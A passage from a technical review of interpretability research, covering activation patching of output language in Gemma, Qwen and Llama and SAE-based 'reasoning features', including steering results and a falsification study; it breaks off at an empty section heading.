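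The effect is much larger on a reading test. Qian and Scherrer picked multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and patched the state just before the answer. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near 0.25, which is chance with four options.

"Content" may overstate what the patch carries. In the reading test, the answer is one letter, so the donor may contain only that letter. In translation, it may contain little more than the opening words of a good version. The reading test also can't confirm that English comes first, because the answer letter isn't specific to any language.

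When the good run targets a language other than English, switching the output language mostly requires patching at layers 22–24, and the switch happens less often. Copying from a run that translates into Chinese moved 44% of Khmer translations into Chinese. The patch did very little between closely related languages, switching 12% of outputs from Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Only about 18 and 12 sentences switched in these two cases, so patching alone gives an uncertain estimate of the layer at which the model separates such languages.

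Evidence from the logit lens supports the view that the model settles on an output language late. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which words would be most likely if the model produced its output from there. For translation from English into Russian, Cyrillic characters had at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the end.

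Qian and Scherrer call the early stage an English default, and the logit lens partly supports this. During translation into Nynorsk, the total probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3%. But the source sentence was also in English, so some of this rise could be the model preparing to copy it. The early switch also works when the good run aims at German, so their appendix's description, a default towards well-represented languages in Latin script, fits better.

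### Qwen and Llama

Qian and Scherrer repeated everything on the base versions of Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last row gives SAE fidelity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error's length to the activation's length.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Exact target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
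| Reading accuracy at the last layer, matched donor | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reading accuracy at the last layer, shuffled donor | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| SAE fidelity | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |

The order is the same in all three models. It is least clear in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10–13 and the matched donor already has a slight advantage (0.74 points out of 46.6) before content is expected to appear. The separation is only one layer, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence when it appears in three models from different companies.

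### The English switch and its missing features

Since adding one direction turns the output into English, a few SAE features might be expected to add up to that direction. Let $r$ be the mean difference, and let the columns of $X_k$ be the decoder directions of the $k$ top-ranked features. Qian and Scherrer measure how much of $r$ the features can rebuild in the best case:

$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_\beta \|r - X_k\beta\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

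A value of 1 means some weighted sum of the features equals $r$, and 0 means every feature is orthogonal to $r$. With 50 features from the larger Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries (262,000 entries), the average was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. So the features describe the direction worst at layers 15 and 16, where it starts to control the output. Using 100 features raised the layer 15 average only to 0.54.

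They then tried to cause the switch with features. They checked by hand which features belonged to the languages involved, which left three to seven per layer. They removed the features for the bad run's language, added those for the good run's, or did both. The ordinary donors had put 76–97% of outputs into English, but all three feature interventions left the figure at 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. Neither a smaller dictionary nor four times the strength changed this.

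This is strong evidence that features a person would label "English" don't work, but weaker evidence that no modest set of features would. Fifty random directions in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional space would capture only about 2% of $r$, so 54% is a lot. The obvious next step is to add the best-fitting sum $X_k\beta$. If that switched the output to English, it would show that the dictionary does contain the signal, spread over dozens of features, some perhaps with negative weights.

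Features did better at separating out content. Qian and Scherrer divided the features active in the good runs into shared ones, active for at least 90% of a contrast's sentences, and sentence-specific ones. They then subtracted the sentence-specific part from the matched donor. At layer 16, the stripped donor beat the full one by 4.6 points and still switched the language, but it was 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features did more damage at every layer. This is separate evidence that content arrives at layer 17.

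In late layers, the mean donor scores higher than the matched donor (36.3 against 31.5 points at layer 32). The researchers had suspected that content in the matched donor was interfering, but the same experiment also ruled this out, because removing the content did not help.

### Clean features at a position that does not matter

The result is nearly the reverse for related languages. At layers 24 and 25, fifty features capture 91–95% of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian. Yet adding or removing the features Qian and Scherrer identified did not change the output language.

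Copying the entire matched state at that layer produced the good run's language in only 6–7% of cases, compared with 0–3% without intervention, so there was hardly any effect for the features to reproduce. At the same layer, copying in a state from a run into English switched at least 76% of outputs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against these particular features, but it does show that an SAE can capture a distinction almost perfectly at a position where changing the state has little effect on the output language. Contrastive selection would have picked out such features without revealing this problem.

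This is probably because the patch acts only once. If the first word is "The", the model tends to continue in English, whatever language the prompt specifies. But Swedish and Nynorsk translations can both start with "Han" or "Det", and for the second word the model can attend to the unpatched prompt, which names Nynorsk and contains five examples of it. Repeating the patch at every generation step would test this.

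### What reconstruction error can hide

A feature intervention can only change what the SAE reconstructs. Gemma's fidelity of 0.90–0.96 means that the reconstruction error is 4–10% as long as the activation. An error of this size can matter because the switch depends on the difference between two activations, which can also be small. Suppose both activations have length 100, they differ by a vector of length 20, and each reconstruction error has length 6. If the errors are identical, they cancel, and the features capture the whole difference. If they point in opposite directions, the reconstructed difference is off by a vector of length 12. Overall fidelity is the same in both cases.

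The result from the stripped donor is also inconclusive, because the donor consists of the shared features plus everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the English signal could be in either part. A simple check would be to patch in the SAE's reconstruction of the good state, without the error. If the output still turned English, the features together would contain the signal. If it didn't, the signal would be in the error, and no choice of features from that dictionary could have worked.

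The other two models provide much less evidence. In Qwen the error is 27–55% as long as the activation. Feature interventions again produced almost no English, while the ordinary donors produced 50–79%, but the interventions might have failed only because the dictionary misses so much of the activation. In Llama the error reaches 74%, and Qian and Scherrer found no feature that belonged to a single language, so they did not run the test. Both of these SAEs allow only 50 active features per token, whereas Gemma's use 100–150, which may be part of the problem. Qian and Scherrer treat this as a limit of the SAEs, and I think that's right. The claim that the English switch is not sparse therefore rests mainly on one 4B model.

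### Pushing once and pushing at every token

All of this is consistent with the evidence that language features matter. Deng and colleagues and Andrylie and colleagues intervened at every token of a text, so the model could not recover the language from untouched positions. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes a similar problem with verb tense, where a single intervention at the end of a verb phrase did not overwrite the tense information in the earlier verb tokens.

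The closest comparison is *LangFIR* by Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), who used the same base model, Gemma 3 4B, with smaller dictionaries from the same collection. They kept features that were active on text in a language and discarded any that were also active on strings of random tokens, since those can't be about the language. They then added the remaining features at the last token of every generation step, with a prompt that asked for a translation without naming the target language. Their score, the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by a measure of translation quality, rose from 2.6 without steering to 26.6. A difference-of-means vector scored 23.9, and naming the language in the prompt scored 35.5. Sparse features can therefore control Gemma's output language when they are added at every generation step.

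Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, got Gemma 2 9B to produce Chinese text from English prompts 98% of the time, and French text 85% of the time, by steering only one feature at one layer. These are best-case figures because the team reported the highest-scoring of three features.

Neither of those studies steered towards English, which again behaves differently from the other languages. Wong and colleagues repeated the ablation test of Deng and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B with their own features. The test worked as before for Portuguese and German, but ablating the top two English features did almost nothing in most layers. Like Andrylie and colleagues, they suspect that English is spread over many features. They think this is because it is mixed up with general concepts. That would also explain why Qian and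 Scherrer could not build the English switch from a handful of features.

A plain direction, found without an SAE, does not have this difficulty with English. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found one for each pair of languages and added it at the last prompt token and at each generation step. Steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. Steering Qwen3.5 9B from Chinese to English produced English without falling into repetition in 82.5% of outputs across the range, while steering from English to Chinese produced Chinese without repetition in 6.6%. Steering between Chinese and Spanish showed no consistent advantage either way. Removing the direction at the last layer of Qwen3.5 2B while it was writing Chinese cut the share of Chinese characters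 from 89% to 18%, and the text mostly turned into English. This removal result is better evidence for an English default than the logit lens, because the experiment did not push the model towards English.

Editing a sparse feature at a single position can still affect the output language. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *Recurrence Is Not Enough*) edited one feature at a time at the last prompt token of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. Of 22 candidate features that were active across four translation set-ups with different languages, only one consistently improved translations when doubled and harmed them when set to zero. For English to Chinese, zeroing this feature raised the share of outputs not in Chinese from 10.6% to 18.3%, and doubling it lowered the share to 7.5%.

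That feature seems to control whether the model starts translating at all, since the same feature works for Russian, Arabic and Vietnamese. The model starts a task once, at the position where the researchers intervened, but it has to keep producing Nynorsk rather than Swedish for the whole sentence. The other 21 candidates passed the same selection, including a check that ablating them shifted the model's internal state in a consistent direction, but their effects on the translations were small or inconsistent.

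## Features picked out from reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Along the way they often write "Wait" or "Alternatively", then check a step or try another method. Researchers have used SAEs to look for the features behind this behaviour. The term "reasoning feature" can mean three different things.

A feature picked out from reasoning traces may mark text in the style of reasoning, even where nothing gets worked out. It may trigger a habit, such as writing "Wait" and rechecking the last step. Or it may carry out part of an inference, in which case changing it should change a particular later step in a predictable way. The Lakers feature that helped Claude 3 Sonnet with the Kobe Bryant question comes close to this last case, though its label has nothing to do with reasoning.

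Steering a feature can raise accuracy by making the model check its work, or by lengthening its chain of thought, which gives it more steps to work with. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers need to compare steering with simply making the model write more.

### Features near "wait" and "maybe"

The best-known method for finding reasoning features starts from words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used it in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, first posted in March 2025, to study a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of 32, using a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from R1's reasoning.

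They then compared R1's reasoning with formal solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that R1 uses much more often. These express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" do. Their ReasonScore favours features that are active near such words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\,H_i^{\,\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

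$D_R$ contains the tokens from two before a reasoning word to three after it, $D_{\neg R}$ contains all other tokens, and $\mu$ is the feature's average activation. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activation. $H_i$ is the normalised entropy of the feature's activation across the ten words, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. High entropy is better here because it rules out features that respond to only one word, whereas the six-emotion study used low entropy to find selective features.

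Suppose a feature accounts for 0.5% of all activation near reasoning words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten words, $H$ is 1 and the score is 0.4%. If it is equally active near only two of them, $H$ is 0.30 and the score is about 0.12%. If it is active only near "wait", $H$ is 0 and the score is −0.1%.

Galichin and colleagues read examples of each of the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection and that made suitable words more likely. This selection makes it almost certain that the features mark a style of writing, but it can't show more than that. Features chosen by contrasting reasoning with other text have a similar weakness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) could activate 45–90% of them by inserting a few tokens into ordinary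 text.

### Accuracy and length

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Galichin and colleagues added each of the 46 features' directions, at twice the feature's maximum activation, while the model worked on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points. On 500 problems, a score around 90% has a standard error of more than one point, so many of the nine gains could be due to chance.

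They took those nine, plus one that shortened the model's answers, and ran larger tests. The table gives results for seven of the ten. Each accuracy is for the majority vote over four answers, and the number in brackets is the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school pupils, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

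| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| #61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| #16441 | 60.0% (14.0) | 95.0% (4.1) | 54.0% (8.3) |
| #25953 | 60.0% (12.8) | 94.2% (4.2) | 53.0% (8.1) |
| #4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| #46691 | 56.7% (14.0) | 94.2% (4.2) | 54.0% (8.0) |
| #16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
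| #3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The abstract reports that amplifying the features raised performance by 2.2% while making the reasoning 20.5% longer. On MATH-500, those two figures come from different features. Amplifying #4395 raised performance by 2.2 points and lengthened the reasoning by about 5%, while amplifying #16778 lengthened the reasoning by 20.5% but raised performance by only 0.8 points.

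The gains don't closely follow the length of the reasoning. The feature with the largest gain on AIME, #61104, slightly shortened the reasoning on all three tests, so extra writing is a poor explanation for these results. Chance explains them well, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the largest gain is four problems and most of the others are one or two. The MATH-500 scores also come from the same problems that Galichin and colleagues had used to pick the features. They compared steering only with no steering, so it is unknown whether a random feature of the same strength would have done as well.

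The effect on habits is more convincing. In one example, the model had to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. With steering, it reached the same answer but wrote about 2,000 tokens instead of 1,500, and added that it had checked the result by different methods and "covered all the bases".

### Choosing features by the words they promote

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, argue that a feature's activity near a word is a poor guide to what the feature does, and select features by their effect instead. They used the same distilled Llama model and Qwen3 8B, with TopK SAEs of 65,536 features on the last layer. They aimed to control five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking by another method, and making a hypothesis.

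For each strategy, they chose a few keywords, such as "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back" for backtracking. They kept features with at least two keywords among the ten words their decoder direction promotes most. This left 143 features in Llama and 357 in Qwen3. They then steered with each candidate on 50 partial solutions to old AIME problems, and GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed more of the strategy than an unsteered continuation. They selected the feature with the most successes.

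On new problems, three AI judges voted on the same question, comparing the features with three other methods. These averages cover both models and all five strategies:

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the keywords' logits | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting a written instruction | 43% | 51% |
| Plain contrastive vector | 62% | 72% |
| SAE feature | 76% | 87% |

The features beat all of these unusually good baselines. The paper's method also picked better features than ReasonScore. In Llama, 61% of the method's candidates could control a strategy, compared with 33% of the same number chosen by ReasonScore.

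Fang and colleagues conclude that the features do more than promote keywords. In one example, raising the logit of "another" produced the awkward "let me check m=another value", while the SAE feature made the model look for another approach. However, the last layer limits what the feature can be doing. If $U$ is the matrix that produces the logits, then apart from a rescaling step,

$$U^{\top}(x + \alpha d) = U^{\top}x + \alpha\,U^{\top}d.$$

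Steering after the last layer therefore adds a fixed pattern of increases and decreases to the logits of the whole vocabulary. This still promotes words, but from a longer and better-weighted list than the handful of keywords. No later layer can process the change, so it can affect the model's subsequent reasoning only through the words the model writes. Once the text contains "Alternatively", the unsteered layers produce the reasoning that follows. This is strong evidence that the features trigger habits, but almost no evidence about whether they carry out inferences.

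Steering in the middle layers could work differently. In Qwen3, features from beyond layer 20 controlled the strategies about as well as those from the last layer. But the judges still counted how often a strategy appeared in the text, so these results also concern the model's habit of writing out these strategies.

### Steering compared with more writing

Fang and colleagues also ran the comparison that Galichin and colleagues left out. They collected wrong answers and had the model continue each one. The baseline, budget forcing, inserts "wait" at the end of the reasoning so the model keeps going. Their method does the same and then steers with one feature, which a small trained network chooses from fifteen. The table gives the share of wrong answers each method corrected.

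| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, budget forcing | 21% | 1% | 6% |
| Llama, plain vector | 22% | 2% | 9% |
| Llama, SAE features | 33% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3, budget forcing | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3, plain vector | 21% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen3, SAE features | 24% | 14% | 12% |

Steering with the features beat budget forcing, which makes the model write more, by seven points on average. The comparison doesn't control for the length of the continuations, though, and steering could have made some of them longer.

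A bigger problem is that the test included only wrong answers. A method that merely makes the model change its answer more often can only raise the score here, but in ordinary use it would also spoil some correct answers. Even if it spoiled none, the gain would be small. Llama gave 495 wrong answers in 4,000 attempts on MATH-500, so correcting 33% of those errors instead of 21% would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. For Qwen3, which made far fewer mistakes, the increase would be about 0.2 points.

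Some of the gain may also come from the network that chooses the feature, which Fang and colleagues trained on nearly 5,000 other problems by recording which features led to correct answers. Choosing among the fifteen features at random would show how much of the gain comes from the features and how much from this training.

Steering in the opposite direction, by subtracting Llama's feature for checking by another method, reduced checks on AIME 2024 from 13 per answer to 9 and made the reasoning 14% shorter. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, but this change is too small to interpret on 30 problems.

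### Reflection at the start of a step

Both of these methods start from a list of words, so they can find only the behaviours that somebody thought to list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, try to avoid using such a list. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied emergent misalignment.) They split the reasoning of a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters into steps and recorded the activation at the line break that ends each step. They trained a small SAE with 2,048 features on data from only 500 mathematics problems.

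The training used no labels, but finding the features for reflection did. GPT-5 classified each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and Zhang and colleagues looked for features that were most active on each class. GPT-5's labels agreed with a simple keyword search, for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", on more than 85% of steps. This is meant to show that the labels are reliable, but it also suggests that "reflection" here mostly means a step containing certain words. (Agreement could be lower on reflection itself if most steps were "other".)

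The researchers averaged the directions of the reflection features in the last layer, then removed or strengthened the activation's component along that average direction. On AIME 2025, the model normally wrote 90.5 reflection steps per problem. Removing the component entirely (directional ablation) reduced this to 73.6, about four fifths of the normal number, and doubling the component increased it to 131.0. Steering along the same direction also worked on science and logic questions.

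The intervention changes only the last token of each step, and only after the last layer, so it can directly influence just the first word of the next step. If that word is "Wait", the model goes on to check something. The experiment is an unusually clean demonstration of a habit because the model does this checking without steering.

Zhang and colleagues used the same SAE to look for features related to confidence, which is harder to express as a list of words. They searched for the features that most reduced the model's uncertainty about its next token, and called the result a confidence vector. Steering with it cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Steps began less often with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and more often with numbers and other parts of calculations.

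Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Thirty problems are too few to rule out a serious loss, but if the drop were as small on a larger test, much of the model's reflection would be unnecessary.

A combination of three confidence vectors raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points while using 13.69% fewer tokens, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. But the method learns new weights for the three vectors on each problem at test time, which could improve accuracy regardless of what the vectors represent. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two other steering methods, but learning weights for three random directions would be a more informative control.

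### Where the habits come from

Whether the habits are new or were already in the base model seems to depend on how the reasoning model was trained. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary text, then trained the SAE further in several ways and looked for close matches to their 46 features. They found no matches in the base model on ordinary text or when they switched only to the distilled model. They found matches for 4% of the features when they switched only to reasoning text, and for 51–60% when they switched both, depending on which they switched first.

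Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features emerge only after training on reasoning. The useful comparison is between the base and distilled models on the same reasoning text, where the share of features with a match rises from 4% in the base model to more than half in the distilled model. But the original 46 features came from an SAE trained on the distilled model and the same kind of text, so we would expect some of this rise for any feature. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the test also misses a feature if training has rotated its direction.

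In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn base models into reasoning models. They trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 50 features, on the average activation of each sentence, and used a language model to name the categories the SAEs found. They then trained a steering vector in the base model for each category. As the base model writes, the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two predict different next tokens, the most active SAE feature determines which vector to add.

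For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering this way at only 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models. It closed 11% of the gap for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. That would fit the results of Galichin and colleagues, who studied a distilled model.

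This is the best evidence that triggering the right habit at the right moment can improve reasoning, not just change its style. The SAE features only determine when to steer, since the steering vectors are separate and the base model does the mathematics. The base model also gets some help beyond the categories, because the reasoning model marks where its own output would have differed from the base model's.

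### Breaking the chain of thought

If a feature carries out part of an inference, removing it should cause a specific mistake. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, removed features from a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that can either reason first or answer directly. They trained one SAE for each mode on layer 13, using 103,000 mathematics problems.

In the thinking mode, one feature (#4416) accounted for 82% of the strongest activations on easy problems and 100% on hard ones. In the direct mode, the strongest activations on easy problems came from four features. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the two modes work differently. This is plausible, but the two SAEs had different training data and settings, which could also affect how concentrated the activations are.

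They then suppressed the three features with the largest total activation in the thinking mode, one at a time:

| Change after suppression | #28634 | #4416 | #8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Formulas in LaTeX, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Final answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |

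Cheng and colleagues describe the extra length as compensation for a blocked reasoning process. General damage to the model is a simpler explanation, since they chose the most active features and a damaged model can easily fail to stop. They don't report accuracy or a control with other features of similar strength. The result shows that a model can write five times as much, with many more "waits", and still fail to give an answer in the required form.

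In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) gave two small models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 2.8B, primary-school word problems, either alone or after three examples with worked solutions. At layer 2, they copied features from the run with examples into the run without examples, then measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

In the larger model, copying two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 2.5, but copying more reduced the gain to about 1.8. In the smaller model, copying features usually made the answer less likely. Chen and colleagues interpret this difference as a threshold of scale, but two models are weak evidence for one.

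In their control, features picked at random often helped the larger model more than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the useful information is spread over many features. But the result could also mean that the gain has little to do with which features are copied. For example, passing the activation through the SAE may itself raise the score, which they could check by reconstructing the activation without copying any features.

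The researchers recorded these features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the features could just represent the presence of worked examples. A better test of inference would change a feature halfway through a written solution. If a feature represents an intermediate result of 12 apples, replacing it with the feature for 15 should make the next line of the calculation use 15.

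## An attempt to falsify reasoning features

Any feature picked out from reasoning traces might respond only to their wording. Ma and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turned this suspicion into a series of tests. They define a genuine reasoning feature by three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** The feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
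- **Non-spurious correlation.** It stays inactive on other text that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance.** Its activation barely changes when somebody rewords the reasoning but keeps the logic.

Contrastive selection tests only the first criterion. The other two needed new experiments, and no feature came through them.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours a stable cue

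Ma and colleagues begin with a mathematical reason to expect trouble. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is a cue direction that all reasoning texts share, such as a direction for the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, modelled as random noise with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions, so without a penalty the SAE could rebuild $h$ exactly.

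The L1 penalty acts on each direction separately. If $x_i$ is the activation's component along direction $i$, the best code is

$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

The penalty shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue drops from 1 to 0.75. With 16 other directions, a typical component of $g$ is $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$, exactly the amount the penalty removes, so about two thirds of the components become zero. With 100 directions, a typical component is 0.1, and only about one in 80 stays nonzero.

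The theorem puts a ceiling on how much of the varying part's energy (its squared length) the code recovers on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \geq 2} z_i^2\Big] \leq b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $\lambda/b = 0.5$, the ceiling falls from about 0.48 of the total at 16 dimensions to about 0.014 at 100. The exact values are lower still, about 0.15 and 0.002. The cue keeps 0.56 of its energy in both cases.

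The conclusion depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing reasoning texts have in common. If a model had a direction for "this line corrects the last one", whatever the wording, that direction would behave like $v_1$, and the SAE would keep it at no greater penalty. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that has no stable direction, but it doesn't establish whether reasoning has one.

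Most of the SAEs in the experiments also have no L1 penalty. JumpReLU's L0 penalty should have a similar effect, since representing a small component reduces the reconstruction error by less than the fixed penalty for activating a feature. Ma and colleagues prove a separate bound for TopK SAEs, but with 50 active features it rules nothing out unless the variation spans at least roughly 850 dimensions. They describe their theoretical model as deliberately simplified and use it only to motivate the experiments.

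### Inserting the trigger words

The experiments cover 22 configurations, most of them combinations of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The six models come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama families. One is the distilled Llama that Galichin and colleagues studied, tested with the same SAE. The reasoning texts came from s1K, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and General Inquiry, which covers a wider range of questions. Ordinary text came from the Pile, a large public collection. No text was longer than 64 tokens.

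Ma and colleagues scored each feature on a text by its highest activation at any token, then compared reasoning with ordinary text using Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two average activations, divided by their pooled standard deviation $s$. The researchers kept the 100 features with the largest $d$ in each configuration (one configuration yielded only 78).

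Next they found the tokens, token pairs and token triples on which each feature was most active, and inserted a few of them into ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the front or replacing random words, and counted the one with the strongest effect. Cohen's $d$ now measures the difference between ordinary texts with and without the insertion. A feature counts as token-driven if $d$ is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5, weakly token-driven from 0.2, and context-dependent below that.

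| Model, layer and reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, s1K | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, s1K | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, layer 19, s1K | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, layer 19, General Inquiry | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, s1K | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
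| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, General Inquiry | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

The paper's headline figure, that 45% to 90% of features respond, covers only the 14 main configurations. Including the appendix widens the range to 43% to 96%. The figure also counts weak responses, and a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation is far from enough to show that a feature only detects words. Many of the features in Gemma 3 4B do look like word detectors, but hardly any in Gemma 2 2B do by this test.

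The comparison is with untouched text, so some of the effect could come from stray tokens breaking up the passage. Inserting another feature's top tokens would have been a better control. In the one configuration that Ma and colleagues analysed this way, putting the tokens at the very front worked best for 70% of features, which suggests that position may matter as well as wording. An inserted "Wait" also hints that the writer has had second thoughts, so a real feature for changing one's mind might respond a little.

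The test does seem to measure something real, though. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated it on the distilled Llama and compared the results with a measure that needs no inserted words. They calculated how strongly each earlier token influences a feature's activation, then took the entropy of that influence. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scores about 1 bit, and one for expressions of uncertainty scores about 5 bits, the entropy of equal influence from 32 tokens. In the distilled Llama, context-dependent features scored higher than token-driven ones in 73–84% of pairs, depending on the layer.

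### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Given a feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning that activated it, Gemini proposed what the feature detects. It then tried to write two kinds of text. A false positive contains no reasoning but activates the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A false negative paraphrases one of the reasoning passages but activates the feature at less than 5% of that maximum. Each round produced five attempts of each kind. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini also gave the final verdict on each feature.

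Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B shows how this works at its best:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that activates the feature | "I need to consider the number of marbles Olivia initially possesses" |
| False positive | "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs" |
| False negative | "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." |

The feature responds to the phrase "First, I need to" and is equally active whether the text is about cleaning a table or planning a sum. The injection test did not detect this, probably because the phrase is longer than any sequence the test inserted. A feature can therefore be classified as "context-dependent" simply because its trigger phrase is long.

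None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, and Gemini was highly confident about 236 of them. Another 117 features from three other models failed, as did nine from two runs that used other ranking methods.

Some of the counterexamples are less convincing than the one about marbles. To discredit feature 14872, Gemini wrote a supposedly non-reasoning text in which somebody works out whether their car tyres are properly inflated, looks for the recommended pressure and figures out which tyre looks low. This is still reasoning, though not mathematical reasoning. Feature 13118 responds to splitting a task into separate parts, and by Gemini's own description the task can be mental or physical. Yet the feature failed partly because it is also active on instructions for packing china.

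Paraphrases can also lose the reasoning. One passage that activates feature 491 is a plan for an answer about the ethics of AI, starting with what to consider first. A paraphrase counted as a false negative for this feature only states that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. A feature for planning should not activate on this paraphrase, because it contains no plan. Ma and colleagues do not describe a separate check that the paraphrases kept the logic of the originals.

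The searches for failures were short. In the 153 cases for which the paper gives counts, three quarters ended within two rounds, and 31% ended after the first, when at least three of the five attempts of each kind must have succeeded. The failures are therefore not just rare exceptions of the sort that a determined search might find for almost any feature, even if a few of the texts shouldn't count.

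Lin and colleagues used a less strict version of the paraphrase test. They measured how much of a feature's activation remained after a paraphrase and subtracted how much remained after they shuffled the original tokens. The typical score rose steadily from token-driven features to context-dependent ones. So the features that later failed the search still tracked meaning across changes in wording better than the others did, a difference that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show.

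### Steering and its side effects

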